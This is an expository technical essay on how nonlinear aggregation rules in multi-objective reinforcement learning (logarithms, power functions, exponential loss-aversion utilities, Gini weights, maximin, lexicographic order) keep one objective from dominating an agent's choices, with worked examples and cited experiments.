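# Nonlinear aggregation of objectives: keeping one goal from dominating a multi-objective agent

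## Why adding up objectives lets one take over

An artificial agent often has several objectives at once. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators care about power output, water for irrigation and the risk of flooding. Improving one usually worsens another. An agent that controls the dam gates therefore needs an aggregation rule, which combines the scores on all these objectives into a single ranking of options. The simplest rule multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Nonlinear aggregation covers the alternatives, such as a rule that gives less credit for an extra unit of power when there is already plenty. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning and AI safety study these alternatives largely to prevent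 domination, in which one objective alone determines the agent's choices, whatever happens to the others.

### The multi-objective decision process

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states the environment can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and the total reward the agent collects is its return. In long-running problems, later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies each reward once for each step of delay, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on.

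*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines the multi-objective version by changing only the reward. Each step yields a vector with one number per objective. In the reservoir, a step might yield (3, −1, 0), for three units of power, one unit of unmet irrigation demand and no flood. The return is then also a vector, and so is the value of a policy, which is the expected return from following it.

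This small change removes the natural ranking of policies. With a single objective, any two policies can be compared by expected return. With vectors, policy X may generate more power while policy Y floods less often, and the returns alone don't determine which is better. They do so only when one policy Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. (Pareto dominance is a relation between two policies and is unrelated to domination by one objective.) The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy Pareto-dominates. Every policy on the front is a defensible compromise, so the agent needs the aggregation rule to choose among them.

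Linear scalarization picks the policy with the highest weighted sum of expected returns, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ, where Vᵢ is the policy's expected return on objective i and the weights are positive and sum to 1. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls such rules "by far the most popular" for problems of this kind. One good technical reason is that a weighted sum of totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so a designer can apply the weights to the reward at every step. This turns the problem into an ordinary decision process with one reward, on which every standard algorithm works unchanged. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, singles out this reduction as the most relevant property of linear rules.

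### Corner solutions

Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide each day between two objectives, A and B, and each unit spent on an objective produces one unit of it. The designer cares somewhat more about A and sets the weights at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The agent maximises 0.6a + 0.4b, where a and b are the amounts produced and a + b = 10.

Moving one unit of effort from B to A adds 0.6 to the weighted sum and subtracts 0.4. This is true of every unit, so the agent keeps moving effort until A has all ten units and B has none. The designer may well have meant something like a 60/40 split, but the weighted sum doesn't specify one. A unit of A adds 0.6 whether B is at a thousand or at zero, so the level of B doesn't affect the choice.

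Now replace the scores with their logarithms. The agent maximises 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b. The next unit of A is worth 0.6/a and the next unit of B is worth 0.4/b, so each becomes more valuable as it grows scarce. The agent stops shifting effort when the two are equal, which happens at a = 6 and b = 4. Under this rule the weights do behave like shares:

| Weight on A | Units to A, weighted sum | Units to A, weighted logarithms |
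|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 4.9 |
| 0.51 | 10 | 5.1 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 9.0 |

In the linear column, raising the weight from 0.51 to 0.90 doesn't change the chosen division, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses it. At exactly 0.50, all divisions tie.

The example is extreme because its front is a straight line with only two ends. A decision process with many states usually has a more complex front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that, if policies may choose actions at random, their possible expected returns form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) adds that deterministic policies, which never randomise, can reach its corners. A weighted sum over such a solid always has a maximum at a corner. Some corners may lie in the middle of the front, so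 a corner solution need not give one objective everything. But weights cannot single out a point between two corners, because such a point maximises the sum only when the corners on either side tie with it.

If the agent may not randomise, the front can also bend inwards, and then no weighted sum can select some of the good compromises. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mine owner choosing between three sites. One site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third some of both. The owner prefers the third, perhaps because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. Suppose the yields are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights that sum to 1, the mixed site always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the site the owner prefers. Tossing a coin between the two pure sites would yield (5, 5) on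 average, more of both minerals than the mixed site, but a weighted sum never ranks the coin toss above the better pure site either.

Experiments support this geometric argument. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) used Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine loses a point for every step it takes and finds richer treasure further away. In their version, the front has ten points and bends inwards throughout. They trained a linear agent at each of 11 weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment ten times. Together, the 11 weightings reached two of the ten points, the nearest treasure, one step away, and the furthest one. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports the same pattern on a synthetic problem, where all 100 runs of linear scalarization ended at the extremes.

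Agents missed points in Deep Sea Treasure partly because of problems with learning, not just because of the aggregation rule. Shah and Jeewa also tried the Chebyshev rule, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. In principle it can reach points in a dent, but it found only three of the ten. Both the linear and Chebyshev learners discovered more points during training but then lost them. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of compromises in memory instead of aggregating early, found nine. Better learning would not have helped the linear agent, though, because a weighted sum can select only two points on a front of that shape.

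### Units of measurement

A weighted sum also depends on the units of each score, which nobody would think of as a value judgement. For example, a warehouse robot might have two scores, metres of shelving stocked and crates still intact at the end of the day, each with a weight of 0.5. Plan X stocks 2 metres and leaves 5 crates intact, totalling 3.5. Plan Y stocks 3 metres and leaves 1 crate intact, totalling 2, so the robot picks X. Then someone starts recording the shelving in centimetres, which multiplies that score by 100. Plan X now totals 102.5 and plan Y totals 150.5, so the robot picks Y, even though the owner's wishes have not changed.

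An engineer who notices the change of units can divide the first weight by 100 and get the old choice back. A weight is an exchange rate, such as crates per metre, so it can't be read as "importance" without knowing what it multiplies. The mistake is easy to catch with metres, but side effects and helpfulness have no natural unit. The designer has to invent a scale for them, and that choice also sets the priorities.

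The logarithm avoids this problem. Since ln(100a) = ln 100 + ln a, the change of units adds the same constant to every plan's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. With most other concave functions (those under which each further unit adds no more than the one before), a change of units can alter the ranking, so applying a concave function to the scores doesn't generally fix carelessly chosen units.

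In practice, engineers deal with both problems by tinkering. For the reservoir, Hayes and colleagues describe how a designer might penalise floods heavily, reward power output and penalise unmet irrigation demand, then train the agent, watch it, and adjust the numbers until its behaviour looks acceptable. They call this a semi-blind manual process. They note that an engineer who wants twice the power cannot just double its reward, because the relation between weights and outcomes may well be nonlinear. The table above shows an extreme case of this nonlinearity. Acceptable behaviour may also be some way from the best available. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanism that should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used one hand-built reward and got acceptable results, and the second compared several aggregation rules and found better policies.

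### Objectives without a ceiling

Even with careful units and a front that has usable corners in the middle, a weighted sum lets gains on one objective make up for losses on another. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, losing 1,000 units of B lowers the score by 400 points, and gaining 667 units of A raises it by slightly more than 400. If A has no upper limit, the agent will accept any fixed loss on B when the available gain in A is large enough.

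Giving B a much larger weight raises the amount of A needed to offset those 1,000 units of B, but the amount is still finite. With weights of 0.01 for A and 0.99 for B, it is 99,000 units. The new weights also make ordinary decisions worse. In the 10-unit problem, the agent now puts all its effort into B. Often no single weight suits both everyday trade-offs and rare, enormous ones.

Discounting can limit an objective's return even when the designer adds no explicit cap. If each step's reward is bounded and the discount factor γ is below 1, the return cannot exceed the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, a bound that Rodriguez-Soto also uses. With at most 1 unit of reward per step, the ceiling is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Under equal weights, an immediate loss of 50 on B therefore outweighs any possible gain on A when γ is 0.9, but not when γ is 0.99. This protection depends on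 the discount factor, which designers usually choose for other reasons. A logarithm does not provide a ceiling, because it keeps growing without limit, though more and more slowly.

### When a weighted sum is enough

Linear scalarization is appropriate when the objectives are substitutes at a known rate. Roijers and colleagues' mine is an example if the owner cares only about revenue. Each mineral's weight is then its market price, which stays the same however much the mine sells, as long as the mine is too small to move the market. If one site brings in the most money, sending all the equipment there is the right decision, even though it is a corner solution. Linear scalarization still works when prices change daily, because the planner can prepare in advance a set of policies that contains a best one for every possible price, and choose from it each morning. Hayes and colleagues likewise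 accept that a traveller who can state preferences about time, cost and comfort as a linear combination can use conventional optimisation.

A weighted sum can also select a balanced option when the front bulges outwards. If the mixed site yielded (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), it would win under any weight on the first mineral between 0.4 and 0.6. Diminishing returns have a similar effect. If output in the 10-unit problem grew with the square root of effort, the linear agent with weights 0.6 and 0.4 would give A about 6.9 units and B about 3.1. However, this balance depends on the environment. An agent that found a way of working on A without diminishing returns would go back to the corner with the same weights.

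Shah and Jeewa's second experiment gives a reason not to drop linear rules altogether. They trained agents at 64 weightings in Four-Room, a grid world where the agent collects three kinds of shapes, and the linear rule clearly outperformed Chebyshev. Its hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of outcomes the discovered compromises cover, was 71, compared with 49 for Chebyshev. Nobody knows the true front in this environment, so we can't say how much either rule missed. The linear solutions clustered around collecting one kind of shape, the red circles, while Chebyshev's were more spread out. A weighted sum may therefore find better policies overall and still lean heavily on one objective.

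### Why safety researchers want several objectives

Unlike minerals, most of what people value has no price. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) argue that the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks proposed for constraining AI systems all require decisions that take account of several factors which may conflict. If so, an agent following any of these frameworks needs to handle multiple objectives in some form. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that each value can have its own entry in the reward vector, and cites work on balancing performance against safety, and on wellbeing, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability. A common setup in safety research has two entries, one for the task and one for side effects.

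Part of the appeal is that people can inspect the separate scores. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking a household robot why it smashed a vase. A robot with a single score can answer only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner could then say whether the estimate or the priorities were wrong. An agent that kept the scores separate and combined them in a weighted sum only when choosing an action would have the same benefit. Some researchers maintain that one number could in principle express the same goals, and this benefit does not settle whether they are right.

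Preventing one objective from dominating is meant to ensure that no gain on the task, however large, can justify unlimited damage elsewhere. It is also meant to limit the harm from mistakes in the scores themselves. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that safety researchers worry about "hard optimizers", agents that push a reward as high as it will go, becoming unsafe when the reward does not quite match what people want. A slightly wrong score may do little harm at moderate levels but a great deal at the extreme. They describe agents that instead shift their emphasis to other objectives once the return on one is good enough, either at a fixed threshold or gradually, as its weight falls.

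An aggregation rule can protect only the objectives in the vector. If the designers forgot to include the neighbours' interests, no rule will account for them. A rule strict enough to protect every objective also gives each one something close to a veto, so a plan that is excellent in most respects can fail because of one bad score, even if someone set up that score wrongly.

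## Diminishing returns and worst-case rules

In the 10-unit problem, logarithms kept the agent from giving everything to A. Any strictly concave utility has this effect. If the agent maximises w₁f(a) + w₂f(b), the next unit of A is worth w₁f′(a), where f′ is the slope of f. The slope is steep when the agent has little of an objective and falls as it gets more, so the agent shifts effort towards the neglected objective until the marginal gains from effort are equal. If a unit of effort produces three units of A but only one of B, the agent compares 3w₁f′(a) with w₂f′(b).

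A concave rule therefore behaves like a weighted sum whose weights depend on the current scores. At the logarithmic solution, a = 6 and b = 4, each objective adds value at a rate of 0.1 per unit, so for very small changes the rule is the same as a sum with equal weights. If those weights were fixed, (10, 0) would score just as well as (6, 4). Under the logarithmic rule, trading one objective for the other makes the reduced objective worth more per unit, so the agent gains by moving back to (6, 4). Concave rules differ mainly in how fast the slope falls as a score rises.

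### Logarithms and products

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying scores, since 0.6 ln a + 0.4 ln b is the logarithm of a^0.6 × b^0.4. With equal weights, the rule ranks options by their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. Economists call this Nash welfare, after John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, in which two parties pick the agreement that maximises the product of their gains.

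In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) treat each objective as a person to whom the agent should be fair. They point out that an equal-weight sum ranks the outcome (10, 0) above (4, 4). Nash welfare, the geometric mean, reverses this ranking because it gives the outcomes scores of 0 and 4. The further one objective falls, the more the other must rise to compensate. If objectives A and B both start at 10, the agent lets B fall to 5 only if A rises above 20, and to 1 only if A rises above 100, while no increase in A can compensate for B falling to 0.

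To learn policies under this rule, Fan and colleagues adapted Q-learning, which keeps a table of the returns the agent expects after each action in each state (Q-values). Their table holds a separate Q-value for each objective. To choose an action, the agent adds the rewards it has already collected in the episode to its estimates of future rewards and picks the action whose totals have the highest Nash welfare. An objective that has received little so far therefore gets priority.

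One of their tests was a simulated taxi that carries passengers on several fixed routes, with one objective per route. For comparison, they searched for the linear weights that gave the best Nash welfare. The linear agent still had the lowest Nash welfare of all the methods, because no set of weights made it serve every route. The linear agent favoured the short routes and so had the highest total reward. The Nash agent came first on Nash welfare and second on total reward.

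In a second test, the agent gathered gold, gems and swords. The linear agent tended to neglect swords. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for swords to 50, the linear agent collected swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent's mix stayed about the same. Logarithms make the Nash agent indifferent to the units of each reward, but only approximately, because Fan and colleagues add a small constant to each score before taking the logarithm, in case a score is zero. The constant matters little at high scores, but near zero it limits the penalty for neglecting an objective.

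Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the best expected Nash welfare is APX-hard, which means that, on standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in every case. Their proof shows that an agent able to do so could also divide indivisible items fairly, a problem already known to be hard. Their own algorithm's Q-values always converge, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be the best one, and the algorithm learned more slowly as they added objectives. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, for Nash welfare, the loss an agent must incur while learning grows at least as fast as (H/2)ⁿ, where H is the length of an episode and n is the number of objectives. Some of this growth probably just reflects the size of a product of n returns.

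The more basic limitation is that the logarithm needs a meaningful zero. Suppose parties A and B divide 10 units, receiving a and b, and would each get nothing without an agreement. The product ab is largest at (5, 5). If A could get 4 units without an agreement, its gain is a − 4, and the product (a − 4)b is largest at (7, 3). In bargaining, the natural zero is what each party would get without an agreement. A designer who scores a robot on tidiness has no such fallback, and the choice of zero affects how much tidying the robot does.

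### The case for geometric averaging

Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a sequence of essays on the forum LessWrong, defends the same kind of averaging well beyond fairness. The geometric expectation of an uncertain quantity is the geometric mean of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of the quantity. Garrabrant counts Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling (choosing each option with the estimated probability that it is the best) and, arguably, Bayesian updating as techniques that tend to maximise geometric expectation.

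Kelly betting is the simplest illustration of the appeal of diminishing returns. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly take a bet that either triples the stake or loses it, with equal probability. Staking everything multiplies his wealth by 1.5 on average, so a gambler who maximises expected wealth stakes everything each time and is almost certainly ruined before long. The geometric mean of the factor by which each bet multiplies his wealth is zero if he stakes everything, and highest if he stakes a quarter of his wealth, in which case each bet multiplies his total wealth by 1.5 or 0.75.

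With several objectives, the product is over parties instead of over outcomes of a bet. In Garrabrant's reading of Nash bargaining, a person who does not know which party he will be takes the geometric average of the parties' expected utilities. A plan that leaves one party with nothing then scores zero, like the all-in bet. Garrabrant has applied the idea to work-life balance, as a bargain between the part of a person that wants to improve the world and the part that wants to play video games. The two parts agree in advance that the first gets most of the time when the person can do a lot of good, and the second gets most of it otherwise.

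A later reconstruction, *unpacking geometric rationality*, stresses that the parties agree on a policy, which may be a probability distribution over actions. If the only two actions give the parties utilities of (10, 0) and (0, 10), each action has a product of zero. A fair coin toss between them gives each party an expected utility of 5, for a product of 25. The higher product depends on multiplying expected utilities, since one party still has nothing after the toss. This method also ranks a lottery above both of its possible outcomes, which conflicts with the usual axioms of rational choice.

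For agents with several objectives, then, the argument is a reason to keep every objective above zero, provided the zero points are sensibly chosen, but it does not show how to choose them.

### Power functions

The logarithm belongs to a family of curves whose concavity depends on a parameter α. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) gives the version common in networking, where the utility of a score x is x^(1−α)/(1−α). Economists use the same curves to model risk aversion and call them isoelastic. The slope is x^(−α), so an objective with a score of 1 has 10^α times the marginal weight of one with a score of 10. When α is 0, every unit counts the same and the rule is a plain sum. As α approaches 1, the curve takes the shape of the logarithm. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin, which ranks options only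 by their worst-served objective.

The table shows the effect of α in the 10-unit problem, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The last two columns show how much one objective must gain to offset a loss in the other when both start at 10 and have equal weights.

| α | Units to A and B | Level of A that offsets B falling to 5 | Level of A that offsets B falling to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 0 | 15 | 20 |
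| 0.5 | 6.9 and 3.1 | 16.7 | 40 |
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 20 | none |
| 2 | 5.5 and 4.5 | none | none |

With α at 0.5, both objectives get a share of the effort, but the agent will still give up B completely if A can go above 40, so diminishing returns alone don't prevent one objective from dominating. With α at 2, the utility of A can never rise above zero, so an infinite amount of A can't make up for losing half of B. The weights also matter less as α grows, and in the limit the agent splits the effort equally, whatever weights the designer chose.

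Changing the units of one objective acts like changing its weight, except when α is 1. Recording A in hundredths of a unit multiplies its utility by 100^(1−α). When α is 2, this divides A's weight by 100, so the agent shifts effort to B. Under a plain sum, the same change would shift effort to A.

Concave rules also make learning harder. An agent has to estimate its returns from a limited number of trials, and the slope it calculates from an estimate is biased. Suppose the true return on an objective is 1, and a small sample gives either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Under the logarithm the slope is 1/x, so the agent calculates 2 or 0.67, which averages 1.33 instead of the correct 1. The agent will therefore tend to give this objective too much weight.

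Larger samples reduce the bias but require more data. According to Ganesh and Aggarwal, halving the error with existing methods took about 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times in ordinary reinforcement learning. They restore the factor of 4 by mixing many small batches with occasional large ones that correct the bias. They also prove that a standard method, natural policy gradient, achieves the same rate without this correction when the utility is smooth enough. Power functions are smooth enough if every return stays above some positive minimum. Both results assume that the utility's slopes change gradually, which excludes maximin because its slope jumps when a different objective becomes the worst.

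### Utilities for gains and losses

Logarithms and most powers don't work for negative numbers, which is awkward in AI safety, where designers commonly score side effects as penalties. Exponentials work for any number. MORE, a rule that Rolf proposed, gives each objective a utility of −exp(−x) and adds up the utilities. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) develops four alternatives to MORE, guided by the observation that people care more about avoiding losses than about making equal gains.

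| Rule | Utility of a score x | Slope | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORE | −exp(−x) | exp(−x) | 0 |
| ELA (exponential loss aversion) | 1 − exp(−x) | exp(−x) | 1 |
| LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion) | x + 1 − exp(−x) | 1 + exp(−x) | none |
| SFELLA, for gains | ln(x + 1) | 1/(x + 1) | none |
| SFELLA, for losses | 1 − exp(−x) | exp(−x) | 0 |
| SEBA, for performance | x | 1 | none |
| SEBA, for alignment (x at most 0) | −x² | −2x | 0 |

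ELA is MORE plus 1. Adding the same constant to every option's total doesn't change which total is highest, so with a fixed list of objectives the two rules lead to the same choices. Smith and colleagues add the 1 so that a score of zero has a utility of zero. An agent can then compare an action with doing nothing, and a harmful effect on an objective always counts as negative.

Under ELA and MORE, raising an objective that is already high adds almost no utility. An objective at 10 has an ELA utility of 0.99995, and raising it to 100 adds less than 0.0001. SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) keeps the exponential for losses but uses a logarithm for gains, so the same improvement raises the utility from 2.4 to 4.6. The two pieces join smoothly at zero, where both have a slope of 1. LELA instead adds a linear term, so its slope never falls below 1.

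SEBA (squared error based alignment) keeps the performance objective linear and squares the alignment objectives. The performance objective's zero point can be anywhere. Alignment objectives measure how far the agent has violated a constraint, and are zero when there is no violation and negative otherwise.

In practice, these rules differ in how large a gain they require to offset a loss. Suppose both objectives start at zero and an action lowers one and raises the other. The table shows the amount the gain must exceed for the agent to take the action. For SEBA, the loss is on alignment and the gain is on performance.

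| Loss | ELA or MORE | LELA | SFELLA | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 1 | none | 1.9 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 2 | none | 7.4 | 594 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 21 | about 190 million | 9 |

For SFELLA, a loss of 1 has a utility of 1 − e, or about −1.72. A gain of g adds ln(g + 1), so g must exceed e^1.72 − 1, or about 4.6, to outweigh that loss. A loss of 3 has a utility of about −19.1, which takes a gain of roughly 190 million to outweigh. The required gain rises so fast because a logarithmic gain must offset an exponential loss. In principle, a large enough gain can offset any loss under SFELLA, but few environments offer gains as large as 190 million.

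With ELA, if two objectives start at 0, a gain on one adds less than 1 to the total, while a loss of L on the other subtracts exp(L) − 1. The agent therefore refuses any loss above ln 2, about 0.69, however large the gain. The protection weakens with more objectives because several can gain at once. With ten, gains on nine can together add almost 9, so the agent will accept a loss on the tenth of up to ln 10, about 2.3. The limit also depends on the starting values. With two objectives, if the one that loses starts at 5 and the other at 0, the agent will accept a loss of up to about 5.

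SEBA squares violations, so the first small violation adds almost no penalty. If each unit of violation brings 4 units of performance, the agent increases the violation until the marginal penalty is also 4, which happens at a violation of 2. It never chooses zero violation when violating improves performance at a steady rate. Squaring penalizes large violations heavily and small ones lightly, which may suit a room temperature but not a count of injuries.

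The gain needed to offset a loss depends on the scale. If the designer measures the losses in units ten times as large, a loss of 1 becomes a loss of 0.1, and an agent using SFELLA accepts it for a gain of 0.11, nearly one for one. With units one-tenth the original size, it becomes a loss of 10, and the gain needed to offset it has more than 9,000 digits. The same formula can thus behave almost like a plain sum or almost like a veto, so most of the work of specifying such an agent is choosing the scale well. In a 2021 workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas multiply each score by a scaling factor before applying the curve. They suggest that a person could set the factors or the agent could learn them, but they left them all at 1 in their experiments.

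### Generalised Gini weights

The generalised Gini rule also favours neglected objectives, by attaching weights to ranks. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest, then gives the largest weight to the lowest score, the next largest to the second lowest, and so on. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the outcome (10, 0) scores 3.3 and (4, 4) scores 4. Two weights can be assigned to two scores in two ways, and the rule's value is always the smaller of the resulting weighted sums.

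In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) chose this rule because it prefers any Pareto improvement, treats all objectives alike, and favours moving reward from a better-served objective to a worse-served one as long as their order doesn't reverse. The weights also make it adjustable. Nearly equal weights give a plain average, and putting nearly all the weight on the lowest score gives maximin. If each weight is vastly larger than the next, the result is leximin, which maximises the lowest score, uses the second lowest to break ties, and continues up the list.

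Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep learning algorithms to use the rule. In the two that adjust the policy directly, the agent estimates its return on each objective, ranks the objectives, and weights the learning signal from each by its current rank, so two objectives swap weights when one overtakes the other. They tested the algorithms on three tasks: managing two endangered species (sea otters and the abalone they eat), controlling traffic lights at a junction of four roads, and sharing bandwidth among 16 computers. In all three, the Gini versions produced more equal results than the originals. In the species task, the rarer population was also denser. The average across objectives was lower, but the researchers judge this loss to be limited.

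Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to users with different preferences. They prove that the policies the Gini rule selects always belong to the convex coverage set, which contains every policy that is best under some weighted sum. An agent can therefore look for fair policies within that set, and the researchers train a single network to cover it. A weighted sum may still fail to single out the fair policy, because that policy may only tie for best, as the (5, 5) division does in the 10-unit problem.

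The Gini rule has a notable weakness as a defence against domination. Unlike a diminishing-returns curve, it doesn't require more gain per unit of loss as the loss grows. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, an agent starting from zero on both objectives accepts a loss of 1 on one for any gain above 2 on the other, and a loss of 1,000 for any gain above 2,000. Suppose the agent has ten units of effort, each of which produces three units of A or one of B. It could achieve 7.5 of each, for a score of 7.5, but putting everything into A yields (30, 0) and scores 10, so B gets nothing. Equally weighted logarithms would split the effort evenly however productive A became, which in this case yields (15, 5).

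### Maximin and its soft versions

Power functions, the Gini rule and MORE all approach maximin as their settings become more extreme. For MORE, the setting is the overall scale of the scores. MORE ranks (1.9, 100) above (2, 2), because the extra units on one objective make up for a shortfall of 0.1 on the other. Multiplying all scores by more than about 7 reverses this ranking. At a factor of 10, for example, MORE ranks (20, 20) above (19, 1000), as maximin would.

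Smith and colleagues use the term soft maximin for sums of concave utilities that favour the worst-served objective without ignoring the rest. Their workshop paper argues that strict maximin is impractical with dozens of objectives, because almost any action will make at least one of them slightly worse, so the agent will usually do nothing. For instance, an action with an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 objectives leaves all of them unharmed only about 4% of the time. Under a soft rule, the agent can accept a small harm for a large enough benefit.

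In *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) turn learning under strict maximin into a search for weights. For any set of weights, the agent can find the policy with the best weighted sum. Park and colleagues prove that the smallest of these best sums, across all sets of weights, equals the maximin value. The weights that give this smallest sum concentrate on the objectives that are hardest to serve, so the agent can't get a high sum from the easy ones alone.

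Finding the right weights doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the maximin policy. Park and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses among rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The right weights are equal, but with equal weights the agent may choose the first action every time and leave the second objective at zero. The maximin policy chooses randomly between the first two actions with equal probability and averages 1.5 on each objective. To lead the agent to this policy, Park and colleagues add a small bonus for randomness. As the bonus shrinks towards zero, the agent's probability of choosing each of the first two actions approaches one half.

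Their algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current weights and adjusting the weights. It decides how to adjust them by testing slightly altered weights on copies of the agent. In a version of Four-Room with one item of the first type and three of the second, the agent collected on average 0.96 of the first type and 2.88 of the second, nearly everything available. An agent trained on the plain average of the rewards collected 0.76 and 2.56. An agent that applied the minimum directly inside ordinary Q-learning collected 0.64 and 0.60. Its estimates started at zero, and the minimum stayed at zero until the agent had collected both types of item, so it had little to learn from.

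At a simulated junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, the return for the worst-served road was −1,455 under the new algorithm and −2,397 under plain averaging (higher means less waiting). The algorithm learned weights of 0.43 and 0.30 for north and south and 0.15 and 0.12 for east and west. These are good results for maximin, but in both environments the agent could improve the worst objective without doing much worse on the others.

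### Units and zeros

Each rule requires the designer to get different features of the scores right. A designer might change the unit of a single objective, such as from metres to centimetres, or move its zero by adding a constant to all its scores.

| Rule | Change of one objective's unit | Shift of one objective's zero |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Acts as a new weight | No effect |
| Logarithm, Nash welfare | No effect | Changes the balance |
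| Other power functions | Acts as a new weight | Changes the balance |
| MORE, ELA | Changes the curve | Acts as a new weight |
| LELA, SFELLA | Changes the curve | Changes the balance |
| SEBA | Acts as a new weight | No effect on performance; alignment must be zero when there is no violation |
| Gini, maximin | Changes which objective is worst | Changes which objective is worst |

Gini and maximin depend most on the objectives having comparable scales, since an agent can identify the worst-served objective only if a 3 on one scale is worse than a 4 on another. That assumption is reasonable for waiting times on four roads, but much less clearly so for a robot's speed and the number of vases it leaves intact.

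### When the worst-served objective takes over

A rule that protects neglected objectives can let one of them dominate. Under MORE, ELA or SFELLA, an objective at −5 has a marginal weight of exp(5), or about 148, compared with 1 for an objective at 0. At −10 the weight is about 22,000. This is useful if the agent can fix the problem. If it can't do much, it may sacrifice the other objectives for a tiny improvement in the worst one.

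Suppose objective A is at −5 and rises by only 0.01 for each unit of effort, while objective B is at 0 and rises by 1. The agent has ten units of effort. Under MORE, ELA, SFELLA and maximin, it puts all ten into A, which raises A to −4.9 and forgoes 10 units of B. Under LELA, it puts about one unit of effort into B, because the slope for B never falls below 1.

An objective that the agent can't improve has a different effect under each rule. Under the exponential rules, it contributes the same amount to every option, so the agent chooses based on the other objectives. Under maximin, it can make the agent indifferent to everything else. If A is stuck at 2 and B could be anything from 3 to 1,000, the minimum is always 2 and all options tie. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if one objective scores lowest under every policy, maximin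 is equivalent to pursuing that objective alone. That objective then dominates as completely as any objective can under a weighted sum. Leximin breaks the ties in favour of a higher B, but only when the worst score is exactly equal across options. If A could rise from 2 to 2.001, leximin would still put that ahead of any improvement in B.

A badly chosen zero point can cause the same problem even when no objective has been neglected. If a designer sets the target for an objective 5 units too high, a satisfactory state scores −5, and an agent using MORE treats it as 148 times as urgent as an objective at zero. A faulty sensor that reads too low would have the same effect.

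Limiting how much weight the worst-served objective can gain would prevent this, but it weakens the protection. Under the Gini rule with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, a unit of the worst-served objective never counts for more than two units of the other, so in the example with A at −5 the agent puts all its effort into B. But with the same weights, the agent abandoned B when effort on A was three times as productive. The rule uses only the scores, which don't show whether an objective is hopeless or just takes more effort to improve.

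## Thresholds and strict priority orders

A designer who can't say how much speed a unit of safety is worth may still know that safety comes first, or that a certain level of it is enough. Rules based on such judgements only compare values of the same objective, so they don't need a common scale. Changing an objective's units doesn't change how the rules rank options, as long as the designer converts any threshold too.

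### Strict priority

Lexicographic ordering ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent compares options on the most important objective and considers the next one only to break a tie. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond et al., 2022) gives the example of Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot must obey orders unless doing so would harm a person. The paper notes that there is generally no straightforward way to express such a task as a single reward without sometimes encouraging the agent to put a lesser objective first.

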